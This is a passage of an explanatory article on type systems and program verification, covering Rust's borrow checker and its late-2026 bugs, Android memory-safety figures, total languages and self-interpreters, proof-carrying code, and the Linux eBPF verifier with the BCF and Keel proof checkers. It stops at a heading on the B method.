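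Andrew Kennedy and Benjamin Pierce showed in 2007 that subtyping is decidable without the reversal. They also proposed banning certain patterns of class declarations. Scala adopted the ban, although Grigore notes that type checking in Scala remains undecidable for other reasons. Grigore's result has little practical effect for Java programmers, since everyday class declarations look nothing like his.

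### Ownership and borrowing in Rust

C and C++ programs can use memory after freeing it, or write past the end of a piece of data. Attackers can exploit these errors to take over a device. Many languages prevent the use of freed memory with a garbage collector, which runs alongside the program and frees data that nothing refers to any more. Garbage collection takes time and causes unpredictable delays, so operating systems mostly avoid it. Rust prevents memory errors mainly through its type system.

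Every piece of data in a Rust program has one owner, usually a variable, and the program frees the data when the owner goes out of use. Other code can borrow the data through references. At any time there can be either several references that only read the data or a single one that can change it, and no reference may outlive the data. The borrow checker, a part of the compiler, enforces these rules. It rejects this program:

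```
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let first = &v[0];
v.push(4);
println!("{}", first);
```

Here `first` refers to the first number in the list, and `push` adds a fourth. If the list has no room left, `push` moves it to a larger block of memory and frees the old one, which would leave `first` referring to freed memory. If the first line had reserved room for ten numbers, the list would stay in place and the program would correctly print 1. The compiler rejects that version too, because its rules don't account for how much room a list has.

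Some necessary code cannot follow the rules, such as code that controls hardware or calls functions written in C. Rust allows it inside blocks marked `unsafe`, where programs can also use raw pointers, which are addresses that the borrow checker doesn't track. The compiler's other checks still apply. Library authors usually wrap an unsafe block in a function that can be called from safe code. For example, the standard function `split_at_mut` divides a list in two and returns a reference for changing each half. The halves never overlap, but the borrowing rules cannot express this, so the function needs an unsafe block.

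Typing rules alone cannot prove that such a function is safe. In *RustBelt*, Jung, Jourdan and colleagues (2018) solved this problem with an approach closer to Milner's, defining each type by a condition on behaviour. Roughly, a function has a type if no use that the type allows can cause a memory error, however the function works inside. They then gave a computer-checked proof that all code that follows the typing rules meets this condition. For a library with unsafe blocks, someone has to prove separately that the code meets the condition, and they did this for several of the most important libraries. Any program that combines safe code with these libraries is therefore free of memory errors.

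Their proof is about a simplified model of Rust. The real compiler and the rest of the standard library belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. People found errors in both in late 2026. In October, the programmer jsnell reported in *struct's lifetime requirements can be bypassed via covariant field assignment* that the compiler accepts some programs written in safe Rust that read freed memory. A Rust type can require its contents to remain valid for the whole run of the program, but the compiler fails to enforce this when a program assigns the contents later. According to *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026), the Rust project says that the flaw is eleven years old and that only deliberately malicious code would exploit it. That should reassure most programmers, but not those who run strangers' code and rely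 on the compiler to keep it safe.

A month later, *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) described several errors that Microsoft's FORGE Lab had found with an AI-powered scanner. Some of them allow completely safe code to cause memory errors. In each case, an unsafe block relied on an assumption that could be wrong: that other code would not stop halfway with an error, that code supplied by the library's user was correct, or that the underlying system would behave as expected.

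### Memory errors in Android

Google has used Rust for new parts of Android for several years. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that memory errors made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, compared with more than 70% in 2019. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall only because people found more vulnerabilities of other kinds.

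Vander Stoep also reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines in Android's C and C++ code. The Rust vulnerability was in an unsafe part of CrabbyAVIF, an image library, where a program could write past the end of a piece of memory. Google fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator would also have made the vulnerability impossible to exploit. The allocator surrounds large pieces of memory with inaccessible regions, so the program would have crashed instead of overwriting other data.

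Chance alone cannot explain the gap, even though one vulnerability is very little data. If five million lines of Rust yielded 5.6 known vulnerabilities on average, the chance of finding one or none would be only 2.5%. Even that rate, 1.1 per million lines, would be about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

A bigger problem is that the two figures come from code of different ages. People have searched Android's C and C++ code for vulnerabilities for many years, while Google added most of its own Rust code from 2023 onwards. The number of known vulnerabilities also depends on how hard people look. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in October 2026, compared with about 100 in a normal month previously. Microsoft attributes the increase to searches with language models. Similar searches of Android could find more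 vulnerabilities in both the Rust code and the C and C++ code, so the ratio could rise or fall.

Raw counts of memory-safety vulnerabilities (CVEs) probably make Rust look worse than it is, because Rust and C programmers report faults differently. Kobzol (2026) warns against comparing these counts in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*. Rust programmers treat a library as faulty if safe code could cause a memory error through it, even if no existing program does. Many C functions can corrupt memory when a program calls them incorrectly, but C programmers usually blame the calling program.

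Judging by Vander Stoep's figures, unsafe blocks also seem less dangerous than they sound. They contain about 4% of Android's Rust code, or about 200,000 lines. At the historical rate for C and C++, that much code would have about 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep suggests that the checks the compiler still makes in unsafe blocks, closer review, and the habit of keeping unsafe code inside small libraries all help.

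The restrictions don't seem to slow Google's programmers down. Rust changes spend about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes of similar size, and Google undoes medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the same people write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer. But Google did not assign tasks to languages at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work people choose to do in Rust.

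All these figures come from Google, which also improved other defences during the same years, so they cannot show how much of the overall decline is due to Rust. But the gap between the languages is so large that it is hard to believe Rust has little effect. Old code remains a risk. In November 2026 Google fixed a critical memory error in C++ code that creates preview images, in a file with a 2017 copyright notice. According to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026), attackers could have used it to take over a phone without the owner doing anything.

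More than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were not memory errors. Kobzol gives the example of a programmer who forgets to restrict an administrator's page to administrators, which can happen in any language. Rust's compiler accepts such a program because its types don't specify who may open the page.

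## Languages in which every program terminates

Rust's compiler, like those of nearly all popular languages, accepts programs that never finish. In a total language, every program terminates with a result on every input. David Turner's *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (1995) proposed a simple total language, mainly for teaching. Turner wanted programs to obey the rules of ordinary mathematics. In most languages, `e - e` may not equal 0 for a numerical expression `e`, because `e` might crash or run forever. The equation always holds in a total language. The computer can also evaluate the parts of a program in any order, because no order leads to an endless loop.

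### Turner's three rules

Turner started from functional languages with Hindley-Milner types, in which functions repeat work by calling themselves. He added three rules.

**Built-in operations must return a result on every input.** Turner sets 0/0 to 0, for example. A function that returns the first item of a list needs a default value to return when the list is empty. Such conventions can hide mistakes, because a program that accidentally divides by zero keeps running with a meaningless number.

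**A type may not refer to itself to the left of an arrow.** This definition breaks the rule:

```
type Silly = Wrap(Silly → Number)
f(Wrap(g)) = g(Wrap(g))
```

A Silly value is a function from Silly to Number with the label `Wrap` around it. The function `f` removes the label and applies the function inside to the original value. Since `f` is a function from Silly to Number, we can wrap it. Evaluating `f(Wrap(f))` then gives `f(Wrap(f))` again, so the evaluation never ends, even though the definition of `f` never mentions `f`.

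**A function may call itself only on a part of its argument.** For example, a function given a list can call itself on the list without its first item, and a function given the number n + 1 can call itself on n. Data is finite, so a function can't keep moving to smaller parts forever. The compiler can check this rule from the program's text.

Under these rules, Turner's language can compute more than LOOP programs can, because its functions can take and return other functions. It can express Ackermann's function, which grows faster than anything a LOOP program can compute. More generally, it can express every function on whole numbers that can be proved to always halt using the standard axioms of arithmetic. Kurt Gödel had established this for a small language called System T, which Turner's language contains.

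### Rewriting programs to fit the rules

The rules still reject many familiar ways of computing these functions. A fast way to raise x to the power n is to square x and halve n repeatedly:

```
def power(x, n):
    if n == 0:
        return 1
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return x * power(x*x, n // 2)
    return power(x*x, n // 2)
```

Here `n // 2` is half of n, rounded down. The function always halts, but the third rule rejects it because each call moves from n to about n/2 instead of n − 1. Turner's solution is to use the binary digits of n, and he assumes a built-in function `bits` that lists them from last to first:

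```
def power(x, n):
    return power_bits(x, bits(n))

def power_bits(x, digits):
    if digits == []:
        return 1
    first, *rest = digits
    if first == 1:
        return x * power_bits(x*x, rest)
    return power_bits(x*x, rest)
```

Each call now receives the list without its first digit, which is part of the argument. For 3⁵ the digits are 1, 0, 1, so the function multiplies 3 by 81 and gets 243. It does the same number of multiplications as the original.

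Turner estimates, based on his own impression, that about 80% of the algorithms people ordinarily write already follow the rules. He conjectures that programmers could rewrite the rest without making them slower, though he admits that Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor is hard to express naturally.

He does have a general method that he calls a sledgehammer. If a programmer can compute an upper bound on an algorithm's running time, the algorithm can count down from that bound. For Euclid's algorithm this gives:

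```
def gcd(a, b):
    return gcd_steps(b, a, b)

def gcd_steps(count, a, b):
    if count == 0 or b == 0:
        return a
    return gcd_steps(count - 1, b, a % b)
```

The remainder `a % b` is always smaller than b, so b reaches 0 no later than the count does. For 48 and 36, the count starts at 36, but the function needs only two steps to return 12. An important limitation is that the program that computes the bound must also follow the rules.

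A compiler that accepts more programs can make some of these rewrites unnecessary. In *Ensuring Termination in ESFP*, Telford and Turner (2000) designed one that estimates how each argument's size changes from call to call, and it accepts Euclid's algorithm. In *Practical programming with total functions*, Voelker (2010) implemented Turner's original discipline by modifying the main Haskell compiler, and wrote a standard library and example programs for it.

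### Codata and programs that should run forever

A web server should keep running until someone switches it off, which seems to rule out writing it in a total language. Turner's answer is codata, a separate kind of data that may be infinite. He treats an operating system as a function from an endless list of requests to an endless list of responses, and a server can work the same way:

```
serve(request followed by later) =
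    answer(request) followed by serve(later)
```

Here `serve` calls itself on a list that is still infinite, so it breaks the rule for ordinary data. A function that produces codata must instead produce at least one piece of its result before it calls itself again. The computer works out the list only as far as needed, so the server takes a finite time over each response, even though the responses never end. Functions that have to reach the end of their input, such as one that adds up a list, may take only ordinary data.

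This rule also rejects some good programs. The usual program for listing all the primes filters out multiples and searches for the next number that remains, and the compiler can't verify that this search will end. Turner notes that the programmer has to build in a limit on the distance to the next prime. Mathematicians have proved that there is always a prime between n and 2n if n is greater than 1, so a limit of n would work.

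### Termination checks in Agda, Rocq and Lean

Agda, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are languages for writing both programs and proofs. A type in these languages can express a mathematical statement, and any program with that type counts as a proof of the statement. If the compiler accepted the definition `f = f`, which never terminates, `f` could have any type and so could count as a proof of any statement, including 1 = 2. The languages therefore have to make sure that every program used as a proof would terminate if run.

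Agda compares the arguments of each recursive call with the arguments of the function making the call. It combines these comparisons along chains of calls and accepts the program if every endless chain would have to shrink some argument forever. It therefore accepts Ackermann's function, in which each call either shrinks the first argument or keeps it the same and shrinks the second.

Rocq's basic check is closer to Turner's rule. It requires every recursive call to replace the same argument with a part of that argument. For other functions, the programmer can name a quantity and prove that it decreases with each call.

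Lean also looks first for an argument that shrinks in this way. If it finds none, it tries to find a quantity that decreases and to prove automatically that it does. The programmer can help with either step. For the original version of `power`, Lean only has to prove that n // 2 is smaller than n unless n is 0, which it can usually do. Lean then translates the function into a few basic forms of recursion, which a small program called the kernel checks. As long as the kernel is correct, an error in the search for a decreasing quantity therefore can't make Lean accept a false proof.

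Turner had decided against asking programmers for such proofs because he wanted a language that beginners could learn without writing any. All three languages also let programmers switch the check off. Lean programmers can run a function marked `partial`, but they can't use its definition in a proof.

### The function that every total language omits

Better termination checks can accept more programs, but no total language can express every computable function that always halts. To prove this, take any total language and list its programs that turn one whole number into another, as p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on. An algorithm can produce this list by going through all texts in order of length and keeping those that the compiler accepts. Now define d(n) as pₙ(n) + 1. The results might begin like this:

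| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| p₁ | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| p₂ | 3 | 5 | **9** |
| d | 5 | 1 | 10 |

We can compute d(n) by finding pₙ, running it on n and adding 1. Every pₙ halts, so d always halts too. But d differs from each pₙ on input n, so no program in the language computes d. If a designer adds d as a built-in function, every program in the larger language still halts, but the same construction gives another function that the larger language can't compute.

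A Turing-complete language avoids the contradiction because its programs may run forever. In such a language, d does appear in the list, say as pₖ. Computing d(k) then means computing d(k) + 1, so d never halts on input k. Meyer and Ritchie concluded more generally that a language powerful enough to describe arbitrarily complex computations must also be able to describe infinite ones.

### Whether a total language can interpret itself

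The argument also seems to show that no total language can express its own interpreter, a function u for which u(i, x) is the result of running pᵢ on x. If the language could express u, it could also express d, since d(x) = u(x, x) + 1, and that is impossible.

Turner accepted this limit and thought it would do little harm. A somewhat stronger total language can interpret the first, a still stronger one can interpret the second, and so on. Research on AI systems that modify themselves has similar chains of proof systems. A total language can also have a compiler written in itself, because a compiler translates programs without running them.

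In *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (2016), Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg nevertheless built a self-interpreter for a total language, System F-omega, which extends System F with functions from types to types. The argument that a total language cannot have a self-interpreter assumes that all programs are represented as data of a single type, such as numbers or text. Brown and Palsberg instead represented each program as data whose type depends on the program's own type.

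In a 2015 talk on the paper, Érdi explains its simplest version of the representation. The program `f(a)` becomes `m => m(f)(a)`, where `m` is a marker that stops `f` from running. The representation is a finished value because nothing can happen until someone supplies `m`. The interpreter supplies `x => x`, which turns `m(f)` back into `f`, and the program can run. A more elaborate version also allows other operations, such as measuring the size of the represented program.

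Writing d with this interpreter would require applying a program to its own representation. If the program has type A → B, its representation has the longer type "marker → (A → B)", and A would have to equal this type. No finite type A can, because the longer type contains A. System F-omega also has general types that sometimes allow a function to take itself as an argument, but they cannot make d possible, because a version of d that passed the type checker would produce the contradiction.

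In *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, Andrej Bauer objected that Brown and Palsberg's definition of a self-interpreter is too weak. It requires that representations of programs be finished values and that different programs have different representations. According to Bauer, practically any total language with numbers and pairs can meet these conditions. In essence, a program can be represented as a pair containing a number for its text and its finished result. The "interpreter" then just returns the result, which was already computed when the representation was made. Bauer called this an abuse of the definition and acknowledged that Brown and Palsberg's interpreter has a good structure that his lacks. He asked for a definition that would capture the difference.

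Brown and Palsberg drew a related distinction in *Typed Self Evaluation via Intensional Type Functions* (2017). They wrote that earlier self-interpreters "merely recover a program from its representation", whereas their new one evaluates the program and returns a representation of the result. But the new interpreter needs a language with recursive types of the kind that Turner's second rule bans, so programs in that language can run forever.

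Ordinary interpreters take a program as text, check its types and return either a result or an error message. Ding and Zhang (2024) showed in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* that System F-omega cannot express such an interpreter for itself. They assume the interpreter would come with a function that joins the code of a program to the code of its argument. One could then write a program that takes some code, joins it to itself, interprets the combination and returns something different from the result. Given its own code, this program would have to return something different from what it returns. The type checker can't prevent this, because all code has the same type and the interpreter handles type errors by returning a message. Turner's claim is therefore right about ordinary interpreters, and Brown and Palsberg's 2016 result concerns a weaker task.

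A total language can still interpret its own programs for a limited number of steps. Greg Brown (2024), in *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*, built such an interpreter for System T in System T itself, using a countdown like the one in `gcd_steps`. The interpreter gives the right result if the countdown starts high enough. But no single System T program can compute a high enough starting number for every program from its text. If one could, combining it with Brown's interpreter would give a complete self-interpreter, and Bauer proved that System T has none for programs coded as numbers in the standard way.

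### How much longer programs can become

Even when a total language can express a function, the program may have to be much longer than in a Turing-complete language. Manuel Blum proved in *On the size of machines* (1967) that no computable formula limits the difference. If a total language can at least express finite tables, then for any computable function h, such as h(n) = 1000n or h(n) = 2ⁿ, there is some function and some number n for which a Turing-complete language needs at most n characters and the total language needs more than h(n).

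The proof uses the same idea as the construction of d. In the Turing-complete language, write a program P that contains the number n and does the following on input i:

1. List the programs of the total language that have at most h(n) characters.
2. If the list has an i-th program, run it on i and return the result plus 1.
3. Otherwise, return 0.

P computes a function that no program in the list computes, so any program for it in the total language must have more than h(n) characters. Such a program exists because the function is 0 on all but finitely many inputs, and a table can hold its values on the rest. P consists of a fixed text and the digits of n. The number of digits grows much more slowly than n, so P has fewer than n characters when n is large enough.

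P can be so short because its text doesn't have to prove that it halts. *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) describes the same effect, that there is no limit to how much shorter a program can be if the proof that it terminates stays outside the program. Adding a countdown wouldn't allow a short version in the total language, because the starting number would itself take too many characters to express. But P's only purpose is to differ from other programs, so the theorem doesn't show that useful programs become this much longer in a total language. Turner's version of `power` is only a few lines longer than the original.

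### Programs that take a million years

Programmers often object that a guarantee of termination is useless in practice because it sets no deadline. A program in a total language can count down from 2⁷⁵, which takes about 1.2 million years at a billion steps per second. Knowing that this program will finish doesn't help anyone who needs an answer by tomorrow. A timer that stops the program after a minute is more useful and works in any language.

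The objection is weaker when people want to reason about a program without running it. The equation `e - e = 0` is true even if `e` takes a million years to evaluate. In Lean, a program that proves a theorem usually doesn't have to run, and the theorem is true as long as the program would eventually finish. But type checking in such languages sometimes runs parts of a program, so it can take impractically long.

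Guaranteeing termination also leaves many other questions undecidable, including whether any input makes a program return 1. A language that bans endless loops but offers no proofs or further analysis therefore makes programming harder for little benefit. Designers who need programs to finish by a deadline have to impose tighter limits. Cedar's designers, for example, left out loops and kept evaluation within polynomial time.

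## Proof-carrying code and checked kernel extensions

Total languages restrict what programmers can write. Proof-carrying code instead lets them write anything, but a computer runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it is safe. Necula and Lee (1996) proposed and named this method in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. They wanted to let applications add their own code to the kernel, the central part of an operating system. For example, a network monitor can install a packet filter, a small program that selects which incoming packets the monitor receives. Code in the kernel can reach all of the computer's memory, so a faulty or malicious filter could take over the machine.

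### The protocol

The host, in this case the kernel, and the producer of the program follow four steps:

1. The host publishes a safety policy. This contains a procedure that turns a program into a logical formula called its verification condition, the axioms and rules that proofs may use, and a precondition that states what the host guarantees when it starts the program.
2. The producer writes the program in machine code, computes its verification condition and proves that this follows from the precondition.
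3. The producer sends the code and the proof to the host.
4. The host computes the verification condition again from the code it received. If the proof is a valid proof of that formula, the host runs the code without any further checks.

The host doesn't need to know or trust the producer. If an attacker changes the code in transit, the formula usually changes too, and the proof no longer proves it. If the proof is still valid, the changed code is also safe. A digital signature, by contrast, shows only where a program came from.

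### Proving one memory access safe

Necula and Lee's policy lets a packet filter read the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, write only to the scratch memory, and jump only forwards, so every filter terminates. A filter must also leave certain registers alone. (Registers are the processor's own storage places.) Their computer, a DEC Alpha, reads eight bytes at a time, from addresses divisible by 8. The kernel puts the packet's address in register r1 and its length in r2. The precondition includes these two guarantees:

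- r2 is at least 64, the minimum length of an Ethernet packet.
- For every i that is divisible by 8, at least 0 and less than r2, it is safe to read the address r1 + i.

Consider a filter that starts with this instruction, which loads the eight bytes at address r1 + 8 into register r4:

```
LDQ r4, 8(r1)
```

The host's procedure works backwards from the end of the program and collects conditions. This load adds the condition that r1 + 8 is safe to read. To prove it, the producer sets i to 8 in the second guarantee. The number 8 is divisible by 8, at least 0, and less than r2, because r2 is at least 64. The read is therefore safe for every packet, so the filter doesn't have to check anything when it runs.

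The same argument fails for r1 + 64, because a packet may be exactly 64 bytes long. The filter has to compare r2 with 64 first and read only if r2 is larger. At a branch, the procedure requires the code after each outcome to be safe assuming that outcome occurred, so the proof can use r2 > 64. One of Necula and Lee's filters reads a port number whose position depends on a byte in the packet and can be as high as 76, so its proof also needs a comparison with r2.

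Working backwards through a loop would never end, so the producer must supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every round. Suppose a loop reads the whole packet by starting with i = 0 and adding 8 as long as i < r2. A suitable invariant is "i is divisible by 8". It is true at the start because i is 0, and it stays true because each round adds 8. Together with the test i < r2, it makes every read safe. The invariants divide the program into pieces without loops, and the procedure handles each piece separately. This proof shows that the loop never makes a forbidden read, but not that the loop ends.

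Necula and Lee justify the method with a theorem that resembles the progress theorem for type systems. They describe an imaginary processor that checks each access and gets stuck at any forbidden one, and prove that a program never gets stuck on it if the program's verification condition has a proof. Such a program behaves identically on the real processor, which doesn't make these checks.

### Why checking is easier than finding a proof

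No algorithm can decide whether every verification condition has a proof or not. Loop invariants are particularly difficult, and Necula and Lee had to write theirs by hand. But anyone can check a finished proof mechanically, because each step applies one of the published rules. Necula and Lee encode proofs so that a simple type checker can check them, and their checker is about five pages of C.

The host can therefore make a sound decision about programs in an unrestricted language. This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because some safe programs have no proof and the host rejects them, just as a type checker rejects some correct programs.

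A producer who can't prove that an access is safe can add a comparison before it and stop the program if the address is out of range. The proof is then easy, because the access runs only if the comparison succeeds. A tool could add such comparisons automatically before every access, and a program that was already safe would produce the same results, only more slowly. This works because a program can detect a forbidden access just before making it, but there is no equivalent test for other properties, such as eventual termination.

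### The packet filter experiment

Necula and Lee hand-wrote four packet filters in Alpha assembly language. Their theorem prover, which they call a toy, found each proof in 5 to 10 seconds, although they sometimes had to add new facts about arithmetic to it first. The kernel would check a proof only once, when an application installs the filter.

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Time to check the proof |
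|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from a given network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two given networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets to a given port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. In principle a proof can be exponentially larger than its program, especially if the program has many conditionals in a row, but this didn't happen in any of the examples.

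They compared the proof-carrying filters with three alternatives on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network. The Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which interprets filters written in a small special language and checks every memory access as it happens, was about 10 times slower. The proof-carrying filters ran about 25% faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, which inserts instructions into machine code to keep its memory accesses within a fixed region. They were also faster than filters written in Modula-3, a type-safe language whose compiler adds checks where it can't tell that an access is within bounds.

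The TCP filter made up for the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets compared with BPF, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with software fault isolation. At the network's average of about 1,000 packets per second, 28,000 packets take less than half a minute to arrive.

The 25% difference is the best measure of the proofs' performance benefit, because the filters with software fault isolation used the same handwritten code with checks added. BPF is probably slower mostly because it interprets its filters, which a compiler could avoid. Necula and Lee optimised their own code by hand, whereas the Modula-3 filters relied on a compiler for optimisation.

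They also tried a program with a loop, a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum for an IP packet header. It ran twice as fast as the kernel's standard C version, and checking its proof took 3.6 milliseconds.

### What the host still has to trust

The proof checker may be small, but the host also relies on the procedure that computes the verification condition. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) reports that this procedure had 23,000 lines of C in a later system for Java. If the procedure contains a mistake, the producer may prove the wrong formula and the host may run an unsafe program. Many proof-carrying systems also had built-in typing rules that people had proved sound only on paper, often for simplified versions.

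Appel removes both the procedure and the typing rules from the trusted base. The host specifies in basic logic what each machine instruction does, and defines a program as safe if it can take another legal step from every state it reaches. The producer must prove everything else from these definitions, including any typing rules the proof uses. Producers can then invent new type systems without adding to the trusted base.

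*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) describes a checker of this kind built for the Sparc processor. Its trusted base is 803 lines of C and 1,865 lines of definitions, compared with 36,000 lines for the earlier Java system and between 50,000 and 200,000 for ordinary Java virtual machines. The first web browsers that ran Java averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, the Sparc checker would have about one such bug and the earlier Java system 12, though the rate may not apply to such different code.

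More than half of the definitions describe what the Sparc's instructions do. If this description is wrong, a valid proof may establish the wrong theorem, and the proof checker can't detect the error. The C compiler could also introduce a fault into the checker, deliberately or not, but Appel and colleagues point out that the compiled checker has only 3,900 instructions, so a determined person could read them all.

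The smaller trusted base means much more work for the producer. By 2001 Appel's group had written about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proofs and had been stuck for more than a year on how to handle data that a program can change in place. Most of this work concerns the typing rules and can be reused for many programs.

### The eBPF verifier in Linux

Linux has a widely used system called eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter) for extending the kernel with networking, monitoring and security programs. Before compiling an extension to machine code, the kernel runs a verifier to check that the extension accesses memory safely and terminates. The producer doesn't supply a proof, so the verifier has to establish these properties by analyzing the code. It follows the possible paths through the code and records, for each register, a range of possible values and any bits whose values are known.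 This is a form of abstract interpretation.

Loops must have a limit that the verifier can establish. The verifier also processes at most one million instructions. *Taking BPF programs beyond one-million instructions* (Alden, 2025) explains that this limit exists because the verifier can't solve the halting problem and has to assume that a program will run too long unless it can prove otherwise. The limit counts an instruction each time the verifier examines it, which may be many times on different paths or in different rounds of a loop, so a short program can exceed it.

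The verifier also rejects some short programs without loops. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example that stores two records one after the other in an 800-byte block of memory. In simplified form:

```
n = get_stack(buffer, 800)
if n < 0: stop
get_stack(buffer + n, 800 - n)
```

The function `get_stack` writes a record of at most the given length and returns the number of bytes it wrote, or a negative number if it fails. If the first record is n bytes long, the second starts at byte n and is at most 800 − n bytes long, so it always ends by byte 800. The verifier works out that n and 800 − n are each between 0 and 800. It adds the two ranges, concludes that the second record might end at byte 1,600, and rejects the program. The ranges don't record that a larger n makes 800 − n smaller.

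Programmers then have to guess how to rewrite a correct program. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied 235 rejections and found that the error message shows where the verifier stopped rather than where it lost the information it needed.

The verifier sometimes makes the opposite mistake and accepts unsafe programs. In *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, Sun and Su attribute these errors to the verifier's complexity and frequent updates, and propose a way to run extensions safely even if it is wrong. The Linux news site LWN reports at least 73 bug fixes between kernel versions 6.3 and 6.13 that changed only the verifier's main file, though many of these may have had nothing to do with safety. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues spent four years applying automated proof to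 the parts of the verifier that track values, and found that some of their computations are wrong in isolation, although a later step corrects them.

### Programs that supply proofs to the kernel

In *Prove It to the Kernel* (2025), Hao Sun and Zhendong Su of ETH Zurich combined the verifier with proof-carrying code. Their system is called BCF (eBPF Certificate Framework). When the verifier can't show that an access is safe, it pauses and writes a formula which states that the program reaches this point and the access is unsafe. For the example above, the formula is essentially:

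```
0 ≤ n ≤ 800  and  n + (800 - n) > 800
```

The kernel sends this formula to an SMT solver that runs as an ordinary program outside the kernel. If the formula is contradictory, the solver returns a proof of the contradiction. The kernel checks the proof, and the verifier continues with the new information. In the example, the proof has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. Twenty of the steps only deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

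These formulas concern numbers with a fixed number of bits and contain no "for all", so a solver can in principle always decide them, which was not true of the verification conditions of 1996. The solver can still take a long time, and solvers are large programs. *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025), a proposal to the Linux developers, gives more than 500,000 lines of code for a solver and about 5,000 for the proof checker in the kernel. The proofs in Sun's tests range from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checks the largest in about three seconds.

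With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected. Alexei Starovoitov (2025), one of eBPF's maintainers, replied that many of the failures looked similar and asked which specific gaps in the verifier they came from. Sun answered that removing duplicates had reduced 1,588 programs to these 512, and that some of them still came from the same source code, compiled with different settings. The success rate of 79% may therefore depend heavily on a few common patterns. If so, the developers could also extend the verifier to recognise those patterns directly, but they would have to extend it again for each new pattern.

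The proof checker also becomes part of the trusted base. When Cai and colleagues tried to describe BCF's checker formally, they found 13 bugs in it. Some rules allowed false conclusions, some steps went unchecked, and some errors let the checker itself access memory wrongly. They showed that an attacker could forge a proof and get an unsafe program past a safety check.

They wrote a replacement for BCF's checker, called Keel, and used Lean to prove that it accepts a proof only if the formula is contradictory, that it makes no memory errors, and that its running time grows at most in proportion to the size of its input. In a test with 1,891 proofs, Keel accepted every one that BCF's checker accepted and 16 more valid ones. It rejected the forged proofs and ran 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker. The host must still trust the C compiler, the formal description of the kernel functions that Keel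 calls, and the verifier that writes the formulas.

BCF's reliance on the verifier is a serious limitation. BCF requires a proof only when the verifier would otherwise reject a program, so if a bug makes the verifier accept an unsafe program, the kernel loads it without a proof. BCF therefore makes the kernel reject fewer safe programs, but it doesn't stop verifier bugs from letting unsafe ones through.

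Supplying a proof for the whole program, as Necula and Lee did in 1996, would avoid this. Nelson and Wang (2021) proposed such a design for eBPF, and *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a more recent prototype. A program outside the kernel finds the loop invariants and other facts, and the kernel only checks them, so it doesn't have to go through a loop repeatedly. The prototype handles only some eBPF programs so far. The safety policy is a further difficulty. Necula and Lee needed only a few rules for packet filters, but a policy for eBPF has to cover all the kernel functions that extensions can call, and someone has to update it as those functions change.

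## Software designed together with its proof

A computer can easily check a finished proof, but finding one is hard if the programmer never had a proof in mind, because the text of a program doesn't record why it works. In *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra proposed developing a program and the argument for its correctness together. Programmers start from a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do, and refine it into code in steps that each preserve correctness. Dijkstra's example came from parallel programming, and he reported that his group had built a whole operating system in much the same way.

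### Deriving a program from a loop invariant

The fast method for computing powers, which Turner had to rewrite for his total language, shows how such a derivation works. *Correct by construction* (2018) also uses it as an example. The specification is to return xⁿ for a number x and a whole number n that is at least 0. The loop invariant comes before the loop. The program will use three variables, r, b and k, and keep this equation true at the start of every round:

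```
r × b^k = x^n
```

Setting r = 1, b = x and k = n makes the equation true at the start. Once k reaches 0, b^k is 1, so r is the answer. The loop therefore has to make k smaller without breaking the equation. Since b^k = b × b^(k−1), the program can multiply r by b and subtract 1 from k:

```
r, b, k = 1, x, n
while k > 0:
    r, k = r*b, k - 1
```

This is correct but takes n rounds. If k is even, b^k also equals (b²)^(k/2), so the program can square b and halve k instead:

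```
r, b, k = 1, x, n
while k > 0:
    if k % 2 == 0:
        b, k = b*b, k // 2
    else:
        r, k = r*b, k - 1
```

The change needed one line of algebra, and the rest of the argument stayed the same. Someone given only the finished program would have to work out the invariant from the code.

When k is even and above 0, subtracting 1 would also be correct. Dijkstra's *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975) introduced a notation that lets programmers leave such choices open, and a calculus for deriving programs. The blogger egdaylight sums up Dijkstra's advice as deciding as little as possible at each step, so that the step is obviously correct.

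### The B method on line 14 of the Paris Métro

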